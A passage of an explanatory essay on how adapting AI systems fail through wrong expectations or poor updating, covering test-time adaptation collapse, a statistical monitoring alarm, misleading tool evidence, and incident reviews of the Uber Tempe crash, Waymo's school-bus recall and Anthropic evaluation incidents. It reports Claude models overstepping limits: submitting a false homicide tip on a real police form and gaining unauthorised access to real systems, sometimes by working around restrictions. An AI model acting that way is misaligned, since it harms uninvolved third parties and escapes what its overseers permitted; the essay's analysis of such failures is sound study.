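|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 2.0 | 0.88 | +0.21 | 0.90 |
| Dog 2 | 1.5 | 0.82 | +0.22 | 0.85 |
| Cat 1 | −0.2 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.51 |
| Cat 2 | 0.5 | 0.62 | +0.12 | 0.68 |

The average entropy falls from 0.79 bits to 0.74, which is what the algorithm is meant to achieve. But the model now labels all four images "dog" and gets only two right, down from three before the step. If similar images keep arriving, each one will raise the probability the model gives to "dog", until it labels every image "dog" with a probability close to 1.

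The calculation did not use the true labels. If the third animal had been a dog, the same step would have corrected a mistake. In effect, entropy minimisation treats the model's predictions as further evidence for those same predictions. It therefore helps when the model's confident predictions are mostly right and harms the model when they are mostly wrong, and the procedure cannot distinguish these cases.

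### From short tests to long streams

The standard benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and fog, to ordinary photographs at five levels of severity. Early tests restored the model's original weights before each new corruption, which hid any damage that builds up over time. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a stream of 7.5 million images in which one corruption gradually blends into the next. They chose the blends to keep a frozen model's accuracy constant, so any decline in an adapting model had to come from the adaptation. They call a model "collapsed" when it becomes less accurate than its frozen copy.

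The table compares accuracy on the long stream with accuracy on an earlier stream a tenth as long.

| Method | Earlier stream | Long stream, easy | Long stream, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% |
| Recomputed normalisation | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% |

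Recomputed normalisation measures the average and spread of the signals in each batch and carries nothing over to the next, so its mistakes cannot accumulate. ETA refines Tent by giving more weight to images the model classifies with high confidence. It did very well on the earlier stream but was almost useless by the end of the medium one. EATA adds a penalty for moving the weights far from their original values, which prevented the collapse here. With a different kind of network, however, EATA scored 38.5% on the medium stream, below the frozen copy's 42.0%.

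RDumb, the simplest remedy, restores the original weights after every 1,000 batches. On average, it did better than every published method it was compared with. But a reset throws away whatever the model had correctly learned, so it brings back the prior error. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) shows that accuracy drops sharply after each reset, and points out that the best interval between resets probably differs from case to case.

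Methods have improved since then. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a 2026 review by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, lists error rates at ImageNet-C's highest severity of 82.0% for a frozen model, 62.5% for Tent and 54.8% for the best method. In Press and colleagues' earlier stream, which uses the same kind of network and the same severity, Tent did worse than the frozen model, with an error rate of 84.4%. The length of the stream probably explains much of the difference, since the usual protocol in the review has 5,000 images per corruption and the earlier stream has 50,000. The review describes the same reversal on a benchmark of smaller images. After one pass through the corruptions, Tent's error rate was 20.7%, against 43.5% for the frozen model, but after ten passes without a reset, Tent's could exceed 50%.

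These tests also differ from real use in ways other than length. In real use, a batch may mix several corruptions, so no single adjustment suits all of it. Consecutive frames from a car's camera tend to show the same objects, and a model that adapts to a hundred frames of lorries may start to mislabel other objects as lorries. Images may also arrive one at a time, which gives the algorithm very little data for estimating the new conditions.

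In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran one entropy-based method five times on single blurred images, changing only the random seed. The final entropy was almost the same each time, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy reached only 34.6%. To address this, they adapt several copies of the normalisation layers, keep them different from one another and combine their predictions, which typically raises accuracy by a few percentage points. Adapting to one image at a time can still help. The method in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) raised accuracy on artistic versions of familiar objects from 41.8% to 43.5% with single images, and larger batches hardly improved on that.

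All these benchmarks change how the inputs look but keep the correct labels the same. Maharana and colleagues contrast this with concept shift, in which the inputs look the same but the correct label changes. Unlabelled inputs that look the same contain no evidence of that change, so a model that learns only from them will keep giving its old answer however long it adapts. Its error would be a prior error, like the courier agent's when its bookings go to the wrong depot without an error message.

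### Why adaptation scores need a frozen baseline

A published adaptation score depends heavily on settings, such as the size of each update step, that a user in new conditions could not choose as well. Researchers often choose the step size by testing several values against the correct labels, which a deployed model does not have. Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, tested ways of choosing the settings without the full set of labels. Only one adaptation method was robust to how the settings were chosen, and it restores the original weights at every step. The selection strategies that worked consistently all needed either a few labelled test images or some of the original training data.

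The order of the images also matters, so *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2023) fixed it for all methods. This makes the comparison fair, but Maharana and colleagues warn that methods can implicitly exploit a predictable sequence. An evaluator should therefore give every method the same stream, then repeat the comparison with several orders and random seeds, and report the worst result as well as the average.

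The frozen copy has to see exactly the same stream as the adapting model. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compares three methods with an unadapted model on identical batches, condition by condition. Comparing a model with its own past performance is not enough. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when fog arrives. Adaptation has helped if the frozen copy would have fallen to 40%. Even a

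 smaller drop, from 80% to 75%, means adaptation has done harm if the frozen copy would have fallen only to 78%.

An agent that beats its frozen copy doesn't necessarily update well. By the review's figures, Tent cut error on ImageNet-C by 19.5 points, but the best method cut it by 27.2. At least 7.7 points of Tent's remaining error were therefore avoidable with the same images and no labels.

A frozen copy of a language-model agent must also be unable to save notes like the one about taxis. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes prompts, small added modules and external memory among the states that a system can update in use. Some training methods for language models also share Tent's weakness. Maharana and colleagues describe one that has a model answer an unlabelled problem many times and rewards it for agreeing with the most common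 answer. This has brought large gains in mathematics, but it rewards a wrong answer when that answer is the most common.

### Monitoring a model that keeps changing

A deployed model may collapse without visible signs. An operator can run a frozen copy beside it. Without labels, though, the operator can see where the two disagree but not which is right. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) offer a statistical alarm that needs labels only for a sample of images from the original conditions, and they used a sample of 1,000.

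The monitor flags an image when the model's confidence in its favourite label falls below a threshold. On the labelled sample, the monitor can measure how often it flags an image that the model got right. In use, it estimates

error rate so far ≥ share of images flagged so far − share of the original images flagged although the model was right

Suppose the model originally made errors on 10% of images, and the monitor flagged another 5% that the model got right. If the monitor now flags 30% of images, the model's error rate is at least 25%. The alarm sounds when a cautiously low estimate of the current error rate exceeds a cautiously high estimate of the original rate by more than a tolerance set by the operator, such as 5 percentage points.

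The guarantee concerns false alarms. If the average error rate since deployment never exceeds the limit, the probability that the alarm ever sounds is below a level the operator chooses, however long the model runs. Schirmer and colleagues set this probability level at 20% in their experiments. The guarantee holds for any adaptation method and any kind of shift, but it assumes that the images are independent of one another, which consecutive video frames are not. It also assumes that the share of images the monitor flags even though the model is right has not grown by more than the share of errors the monitor misses. Checking this second assumption requires labels from the new conditions. The assumption held for nearly all the adapting models they tested, apart from small violations early on.

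After each update, the monitor runs the model on the old labelled sample and chooses the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones. With a fixed threshold, it would flag fewer and fewer images, because Tent makes a model more confident whether or not it is right. Resetting the threshold probably explains how the monitor can detect a collapse even though the collapsed model may be very confident. A model that labels every image a dog gets most of the old images wrong too, so the new threshold flags almost everything. When Schirmer and colleagues deliberately made Tent collapse with a very large step size, the monitor raised an alarm soon afterwards.

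The alarm also went off within 25 batches under severe noise. It did not go off on unchanged images or on satellite photographs whose gradual changes did little harm. For one family of methods, which adapt only the last layer of the network, confidence predicted errors poorly, and the alarm failed under severe shift until the researchers replaced confidence with another measure.

The alarm is not guaranteed to sound quickly, because the monitor averages over the whole period since deployment, and a long period with few errors delays it. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 1,000 batches and then jumps to 50%. Even a monitor that had every correct label would need another 143 batches before the average passed 15%. If the jump came after only 100 batches, it would need 15. Schirmer and colleagues accept that the delay may be too long where a late alarm does much more harm than a false one. An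 alarm also does not show whether the new conditions or the adaptation caused the errors. The operator could check by labeling a small sample of recent images and running the frozen copy on it.

### When a tool is worse than no tool

Agents that use tools have a similar problem, because they adapt to whatever a tool returns, which may be wrong. Tests usually measure how much a working tool helps. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) adds a comparison with an agent that gets no evidence. The agent had the same prompt, available actions and eight-step limit in all three conditions, and only the tool's replies varied. They contained correct evidence, misleading evidence or no evidence, in which case the agent had to rely on what it already knew.

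The main tasks were HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, and FEVER, in which the agent checks whether evidence supports a claim. To create misleading evidence, the researchers replaced the requested text with paragraphs from other pages. They also ran a small test with arithmetic problems and a calculator whose answers were wrong by about 10%. HotpotQA scores measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers. The last column is calculated from the other three.

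| Task and model | Correct evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence | How often the tool must be right to be worth using |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 7% of runs |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 44% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 79% |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 77% |
| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 55% |

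Every model did worse with misleading evidence than with none. The last column assumes that in any given run the tool is either right throughout or wrong throughout. Using it then pays on average if it is right in more than this share of runs:

(score with no evidence − score with misleading evidence) ÷ (score with correct evidence − score with misleading evidence)

The more an agent knows already, the more reliable a tool has to be. Llama knew so few of the answers that it had almost nothing to lose by searching. GPT-4o would have done better to ignore the search tool if it misled in more than about one run in five. (All these models date from 2024, so the scores say little about current agents, but an evaluator can make the same calculation for any agent.)

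A single misleading search hurt Qwen much less than constant bad evidence did. When only the first search misled it and later ones worked, Qwen scored 39.1 on HotpotQA, well above its score with no evidence. When every search returned text from a page on the right topic that did not contain the answer, it scored 9.5.

The agents could have produced these results without believing everything they read. With misleading evidence, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps, which suggests that it often kept searching until it ran out. An agent that distrusts every page but never stops searching will score no better than one that believes them all. Its mistake would be choosing to keep searching when it could have stopped and answered from memory.

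As with the agent that read half a sales table, the type of error depends on whether the tool's replies looked wrong. Relying on a search tool that returns paragraphs about the wrong subject is an updating error. Trusting a calculator that is wrong by 10% is mostly a prior error, because repeating the calculation gives the same wrong answer, although an agent that can do the sum itself can check it.

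Warning the agents that the tool might be unreliable added only 1.4 to 5.7 points on HotpotQA when some of the replies were misleading. Zhang and colleagues also tried a filter that ran every search twice and passed on the result only if the two replies shared at least half their words. For Qwen, the filter blocked every misleading reply but raised scores by at most 5.9 points. For Llama, scores fell by up to 4.8 points, probably because an agent that knows few answers needs whatever evidence it can get.

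The filter also rejected a lot of good evidence. When 30% of replies were misleading, it passed 527 of 1,043 results (51%), close to the 49% of cases in which two independent replies would both be correct. Without the filter, the agent would have received correct evidence about 70% of the time.

### Slow responses and false responses

Any rule that protects an agent from noise also delays its response to real changes. Suppose the courier agent calls in a person after a certain number of failures in a row. As before, a changed tool fails 90% of the time and an unchanged one 10%.

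| Failures in a row before the agent responds | Average number of calls before it responds to a real change | Average number of calls before a false response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 110 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 1,110 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 11,110 |

The best number of failures to wait for before responding depends on how often the tool changes and how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose the tool changes once in 10,000 calls, and a false response does as much harm as one call of delay. Waiting for three failures then does about 12.7 units of harm per 10,000 calls, 9 of them from false responses. Waiting for four does 6.1 units and waiting for five does 7.0, so four is best. If a call of delay is ten times as harmful as a false response, waiting for three is best.

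An evaluator should therefore use separate runs to measure the two mistakes, reacting to noise and being slow to recognise a real change. In some runs nothing changes, but the agent meets ordinary failures, brief outages and an occasional misleading reply. A frozen copy of the agent does not adapt to any of these, so the adapting agent's extra loss comes from false responses. In other runs there is a real and lasting change, and the evaluator compares the agent with a copy that has been told about it. Here the agent's extra loss comes from having to discover the change, and even a perfect learner with the same prior would incur part of it. A benchmark needs both kinds of run, because real changes alone favour an agent that overreacts and noise alone favours an agent that never learns.

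With both measurements, an evaluator can also compare two agents more fairly. If one responds sooner to real changes and makes fewer false responses, it uses the evidence better. If it responds sooner but makes more false responses, the two may read the evidence equally well and differ only in their priors about how often the tool changes. The evaluator can test this by telling both agents how often the tool changes and running them again. If the difference disappears, it came from their priors.

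## How should an incident review separate the two errors?

A reviewer can't rerun an incident the way an evaluator can repeat a test, so they have to reconstruct it from whatever records exist. To separate the two errors, the reviewer needs to know when evidence of the new situation became available, when a competent agent with the same prior would have changed course, when the real agent did, and when it became too late to prevent the harm. Loss up to the point where the competent agent would have changed course is prior error, and any further loss is updating error.

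The courier agent's calls four to ten were updating errors, but they may have done no harm. If the courier company takes bookings until noon, an agent that works out the new name at half past eleven still gets every parcel collected. If bookings had closed just after the first call, no agent with that prior could have got the parcels collected, so the prior error would have caused all the harm, however badly the agent updated afterwards.

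### Five steps and the records they need

| Step | What the reviewer establishes | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the knowledge available at deployment | What a competent developer could have known, and what the agent expected | Model and harness versions, instructions, tool descriptions, test results, lists of hazards, earlier incidents and suppliers' notices, all dated |
| 2. Date the evidence | When each sign of the new situation became available | Raw inputs and tool replies, timed by one clock |
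| 3. Mark the turning point | When a competent agent would have changed course, and whether that was soon enough | Error rates of sensors and tools, and a simulation or reference agent |
| 4. Follow the evidence through the agent | Whether the agent received it, kept it, understood it and acted on it | The exact input to the model, the contents of its memory at each step, its predictions or reasoning, and the actions it proposed and took |
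| 5. Repeat for the operator and the developer | What people could have noticed, and when | Alerts, screens, staffing, complaints, earlier reviews, and the dates of decisions and patches |

The reviewer should write down the results of step 1 before reading about the incident. Once they know what happened, any old warning that fits will seem more important than it did among hundreds of others.

Step 2 requires the raw inputs as well as the text that reached the model, because the harness may have cut off some of the evidence.

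The turning point is usually the hardest part to establish, because it depends on how much each piece of evidence should have counted. A reviewer who knows the tool's failure rates can calculate the turning point. Otherwise, several experts can go through the log separately and mark where they would have changed course, which gives a range. If the agent changed course within that range, the reviewer has no good grounds for finding an updating error.

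Step 4 matters most for choosing a remedy. An agent that never received the evidence needs better sensors or a different harness, and one that lost it needs better memory. If the agent had the evidence but misread it, its training may be at fault, or its hypotheses may not have included the true explanation. If it read the evidence correctly but kept acting as before, the reviewer should look at the rules that turn its beliefs into actions. Reviewers cannot tell these cases apart from a log of actions alone, for the same reason that they can rarely infer a prior from behaviour alone.

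### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel and was supposed to take over if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and obtained a record of how the software had classified the woman and where it had predicted she would go. This timeline follows the agency's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

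| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
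| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The prior error was in the design, which did not account for jaywalking. The software predicted where an object would go partly from a "goal" typical of its class, such as following a lane, and it assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. This error was avoidable, because Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the software was driving.

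The updating error, in the terms of step 4, was that the software received the evidence but did not keep it. Whenever it changed the pedestrian's classification, it predicted her path afresh, without using the record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating her as a newly detected object, even though it tracked her for more than four seconds.

The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², but because of its limits on sudden braking, it took 1.4 seconds to reach that rate. Based on the speeds in NTSB's table, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within these limits, so it could have stopped short of the pedestrian if it had started braking about 2.2 seconds before impact or earlier. At 2.2 seconds, the software still classified her as a bicycle moving along the next lane.

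Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which allowed for jaywalking and kept an object's history after reclassifying it. According to Uber, the new software would have recognised the victim as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than four seconds before impact, preventing the crash. This suggests that a good system had ample time to react. The simulation doesn't show how much each correction contributed, because the new software contained both.

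To find out, a reviewer would need to run the simulation with the original software, with only the jaywalking goal added, with only the history kept, and with both changes. If keeping the history alone were enough to prevent the crash, an agent with the same wrong prior could have recovered, and the crash would count as updating error. If either change alone were enough, the crash required both faults, and any percentage split between them would be arbitrary. One clue in the NTSB report is that the old software could sometimes predict from a pedestrian's movement that they would cross away from a crosswalk, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It was therefore capable of the right prediction, but it never classified this woman as a pedestrian.

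A further failure came after the software had reached roughly the right belief. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. After the delay, the software calculated that it could no longer avoid a collision within its limits. It was designed not to brake hard merely to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit her at about 39 mph. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from the moment the software recognised the emergency, and the brakes had responded instantly, it would have hit her at about 18 mph.

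The operator began looking down towards the centre console six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it, so she missed almost all the evidence. NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that people could see much better there than the dashboard video suggests. The pedestrian appears in the video only about two seconds before impact, so a reviewer who relied on it might conclude that even an attentive operator had too little time. Reviewers have to date evidence from when the person or system could perceive it, which may differ from when a camera recorded it.

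Uber made an updating error over a period of months, because it had evidence that its operators were not always watching the road but still expected one person to stay alert. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, and it dismissed or retrained them. During that period it also reduced the number of operators per car from two to one. It checked the cameras that faced the operators infrequently, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation, and the NTSB found no sign that it had ever reviewed this operator's videos.

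Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking for whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Reviewers who stopped after step 4 would have missed most of this.

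### A fleet that keeps passing school buses

In Tempe, each belief lasted a second or two. With a fleet, the reviewer also has to track what the company learned between incidents. Waymo's robotaxis have repeatedly passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms, which is illegal in Texas and endangers children crossing the road.

Waymo's account is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. Waymo's cars are designed not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could conclude that it was in the bus's way and drive on. The error came from a false expectation about the bus, which the new release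 had introduced. Within a single encounter, though, it looks like an updating error, because the car abandoned a correct decision while the bus's lights were still flashing.

Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October, after noticing that such events had become more common. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened, because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week. On 30 October Waymo decided to issue a fix outside its usual release schedule, and it updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December.

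Fifty-six days passed between the first known case and the end of the rollout. To judge how much of that delay was excessive, a reviewer would need the date of every incident and the date when someone at Waymo first saw it. One event in two million miles is weak evidence of a defect, but several in a fortnight are strong evidence. The reviewer should also ask what Waymo could have done before it understood the cause. The Austin school district asked it to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, a step that required knowing only that something was wrong. Tanya Topka, who directs the regulator's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had done so.

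*Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) reports Waymo's public reply that high safety standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better" and that it believed the updates had meaningfully improved performance. Waymo also believed its cars now handled stopped school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The same article reports that the school district had counted five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had made software updates. Because the fix reached the cars over 12 days, a reviewer would have to check which version each car in those incidents was running.

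On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. It states in its filing that most of the incidents it identified in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had completed the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

This does not by itself show that the fix failed. The rollout ended eight weeks after the first known case and almost 51 weeks before the query. At a constant rate, about 86% of the incidents would have come after the fix. Suppose there were 50 incidents, 20 before the fix and 30 after. The rate would have fallen from 2.5 a week to 0.6, or to about 0.8 if we leave out 15 weeks of school holidays. To tell whether the fix worked, the regulator needs the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus for each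 version of the software.

The review also needs to group the incidents by cause. One case from 12 January 2026 looks very different from the defect in the recall. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent its remote assistants the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

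The car recognised that it was uncertain and asked for help, which is usually right, but the answer was wrong. Whether the car should have believed the answer depends on how sure it already was. Suppose it was 90% sure that the signals were active, and that the assistants answer such questions wrongly one time in 50. After the "No", it should still have put the probability that the signals were active at about 16%. That is probably too high a risk to take near a bus picking up children, so the car could have updated correctly and still acted wrongly. To review the assistant's part, an investigator would need to know what images were on the assistant's screen and how long the assistant had to answer.

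If most of the later incidents involve the old defect, Waymo's fix failed, and the company was slow to notice. If they have new causes, each may have begun as a prior error, although a company with this record had good reason to look for other ways its cars might pass a school bus. Human drivers are a low standard for comparison here, because five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January.

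### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in and submitted the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026).

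Step 1 points to an avoidable prior error by the developer. Anyone who picks random pages from the live web should expect some to have forms that reach real people, and the evaluation could have blocked submissions or used copies of the pages. Anthropic appears to accept part of this. A summary of its report, posted on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR as *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), states that clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits could probably have prevented some of the failures. It adds that vague tasks are common in ordinary use, so Anthropic does not rely on better instructions alone.

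The model's own error is harder to classify. It may have assumed that a page in an exercise was not real, and failed to revise that assumption when it read about an actual murder. It may have known the site was real and taken "carry out a task" as permission to submit. Or it may have known that it should not submit and done so anyway, in which case neither prior error nor updating error describes the problem well. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given, but the public accounts of the Philadelphia case do not mention a restriction.

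Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The test instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the internet. The instructions gave Claude a false prior, so the remaining question is when it should have rejected that prior based on what it saw online.

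Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the tip on 7 October, as reported in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the model submitted it. A reviewer would divide this delay at the moment when someone at Anthropic first recognised the problem. Better monitoring would have shortened the first part, when the evidence was in a transcript that nobody had read or understood. A faster reporting process would have shortened the second, when the company knew but had not yet told the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of these cases as minimal. In Philadelphia, that was partly because of the spam filter.

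### Replaying the incident

Often a reviewer can choose between such explanations by rerunning the agent from a saved point and changing one thing. For the false tip, the reviewer would restart the model just before it submitted the form, using a harmless copy of the page. In one set of reruns, the reviewer would add a banner to the page with the notice that detectives read every tip. In another, the reviewer would instead add an instruction not to submit forms. If the banner stopped the model, the model had probably not understood that the site was real. If only the instruction stopped it, it had probably misunderstood what it was allowed to do.

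| Change at the saved point | What a better result suggests |
|---|---|
| Supply evidence that existed but never reached the agent | The sensors or harness failed to deliver it |
| Repeat evidence that the agent had seen earlier | The agent lost it |
| State the same evidence more plainly | The agent did not understand it |
| Remove a misleading message | The agent trusted bad evidence |
| Show the agent its own correct conclusion and ask it to choose again | The agent did not act on what it had worked out |

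Telling the agent about the new conditions at the start almost always helps, so an improvement from doing this is weak evidence of which error the agent made.

A language model's output varies from run to run, so one rerun is almost no evidence. If the original version fails in 8 of 10 reruns and the edited version in 5 of 10, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in three. With the same failure rates over 100 reruns of each, there would be little doubt that the edit made a difference.

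The edit also has to match the state of the world. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, froze agents mid-task and saved each agent's history and everything it had changed. Another model then took over from the saved point. In one set of tasks, agents filled in the slots of a plan, such as meals or venues, one at a time, and each saved point came after an agent had entered a wrong value.

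The researchers left the wrong value in the plan and edited only the history. When they added a truthful note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value, the new model got 66% of the next few slots right, compared with 51% after an equally long note with no useful content. When they instead rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value itself, the new model got 44% right, compared with 50% for the unedited history. Both edits contained the correct value, but the rewritten history also implied that the slot needed no further work.

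A second experiment also varied the state of the database. After an agent had written to it, Pakhomov and colleagues either kept the change or undid it, and they showed the next model a receipt reporting either success or failure.

| State of the database | Tasks completed after a failure receipt | Tasks completed after a success receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Change undone | 45% | 28% |
| Change kept | 38% | 49% |

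Receipts helped when they were true and did harm when they were false. The researchers chose the errors and edits, and most of the models were continuing another model's work, so these figures do not show how often such mismatches arise in practice. Most runs in the planning tasks also used all their allowed steps, which may have exaggerated the differences.

A replay in an incident review must therefore restore the agent's environment as well as the conversation. Suppose the courier company has blocked the shop's account because of the failed calls, and a reviewer deletes those calls from the agent's history to see how it behaves with a fresh start. If the account is still blocked, the agent will fail again without knowing why, and the reviewer may wrongly conclude that it cannot learn the new field name. The reviewer should also run a version with an irrelevant edit of the same length,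 because adding any text can change what a model does.

Pakhomov and colleagues checked their restorations by starting five copies from the same point, giving each the same scripted actions as an uninterrupted run, and confirming that all six ended in the same state. Reviewers of real incidents can seldom restore the original conditions this exactly. The developer may have withdrawn the model version, nobody can restore another organisation's website, and a simulated pedestrian follows the recorded path even if the simulated car behaves differently.

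### Automated searches for the error

Agent logs can run to thousands of steps, so developers increasingly have models read them. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested this on failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The models had to name the agent responsible and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time but found the decisive step in only 14.2% of cases. Current models may do much better, but a reviewer can still test a model's answer by correcting the step it named and replaying the run.

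The decisive step also may not be where the agent made its updating error. In the courier case, correcting the first call would have prevented the morning's problems, but the agent could not have known that the call was wrong.

Automated searches can also miss whole incidents. Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for unauthorised access. That search left out a group of transcripts that also turned out to involve internet access, and one of them contained a fourth incident from seven months earlier. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other case of similar severity.

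Tool confirmations can also mislead a search. In the source runs for Pakhomov and colleagues' planning tasks, agents declared the job finished 1,074 times. In 393 of those runs, the plan contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as successfully entered. The tool had confirmed only that it saved the value, so a search for error messages would not have found the mistake.

### When reviewers know how it ended

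Knowing the outcome distorts a reviewer's judgement in two ways. Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable than it was. Outcome bias makes a decision seem worse because it turned out badly.

Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Some were not told the result, while others were told that one of four possible outcomes had occurred. Those told that the British had won judged that a British victory had been 57% likely, compared with 34% among those not told the result. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but they still rated the outcome they had read about as more likely. They were largely unaware that knowing it had affected their answers.

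Hindsight bias makes both kinds of error look worse in an incident review. The reviewer overestimates what a competent developer would have foreseen, which makes unavoidable prior error look avoidable. The reviewer also sets the turning point too early, because the first odd reading now seems a clear sign of what followed, and this makes the updating error look larger.

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave people all the information a decision-maker had and asked them to rate the decision. In one case, a surgeon goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. People rated the decision more highly if the patient survived than if he died, although the risk was the same. Most of those asked agreed that the outcome should not affect their rating.

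Experts also let outcomes bias their judgment of decisions. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) had 112 anaesthetists judge medical cases that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. The same bias can make reviewers too lenient when nobody gets hurt. None of the school-bus incidents in Waymo's recall report involved a collision, but the cars' decisions would have been the same if a child had then stepped out.

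The best safeguard is to keep the outcome from the people who judge the decision. One person prepares the log and cuts it off at several points before the end. At each point, other reviewers state what they think is happening, how sure they are and what they would do. They also receive logs from similar runs that ended well, because otherwise they will guess that every log leads to a disaster. For the courier agent, these would include mornings when a call failed once and the retry worked.

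A famous crash can't be reviewed blind, because every qualified reviewer knows how it ended. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) found that hindsight bias shrinks when people have to explain how a different result could have happened, so reviewers should at least write that explanation before they set the turning point. It also helps to count how often the same warning appeared and no harm followed.

An AI model can serve as a blind reviewer as often as needed, because each new copy sees only the part of the log it is given. But it may recognise a well-known incident from its training data, and it may also have outcome bias. The review team can test for outcome bias by giving some copies the log with a good ending and others the same log with a bad ending, then comparing where they place the agent's mistake.

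## Who is at fault for each kind of error?

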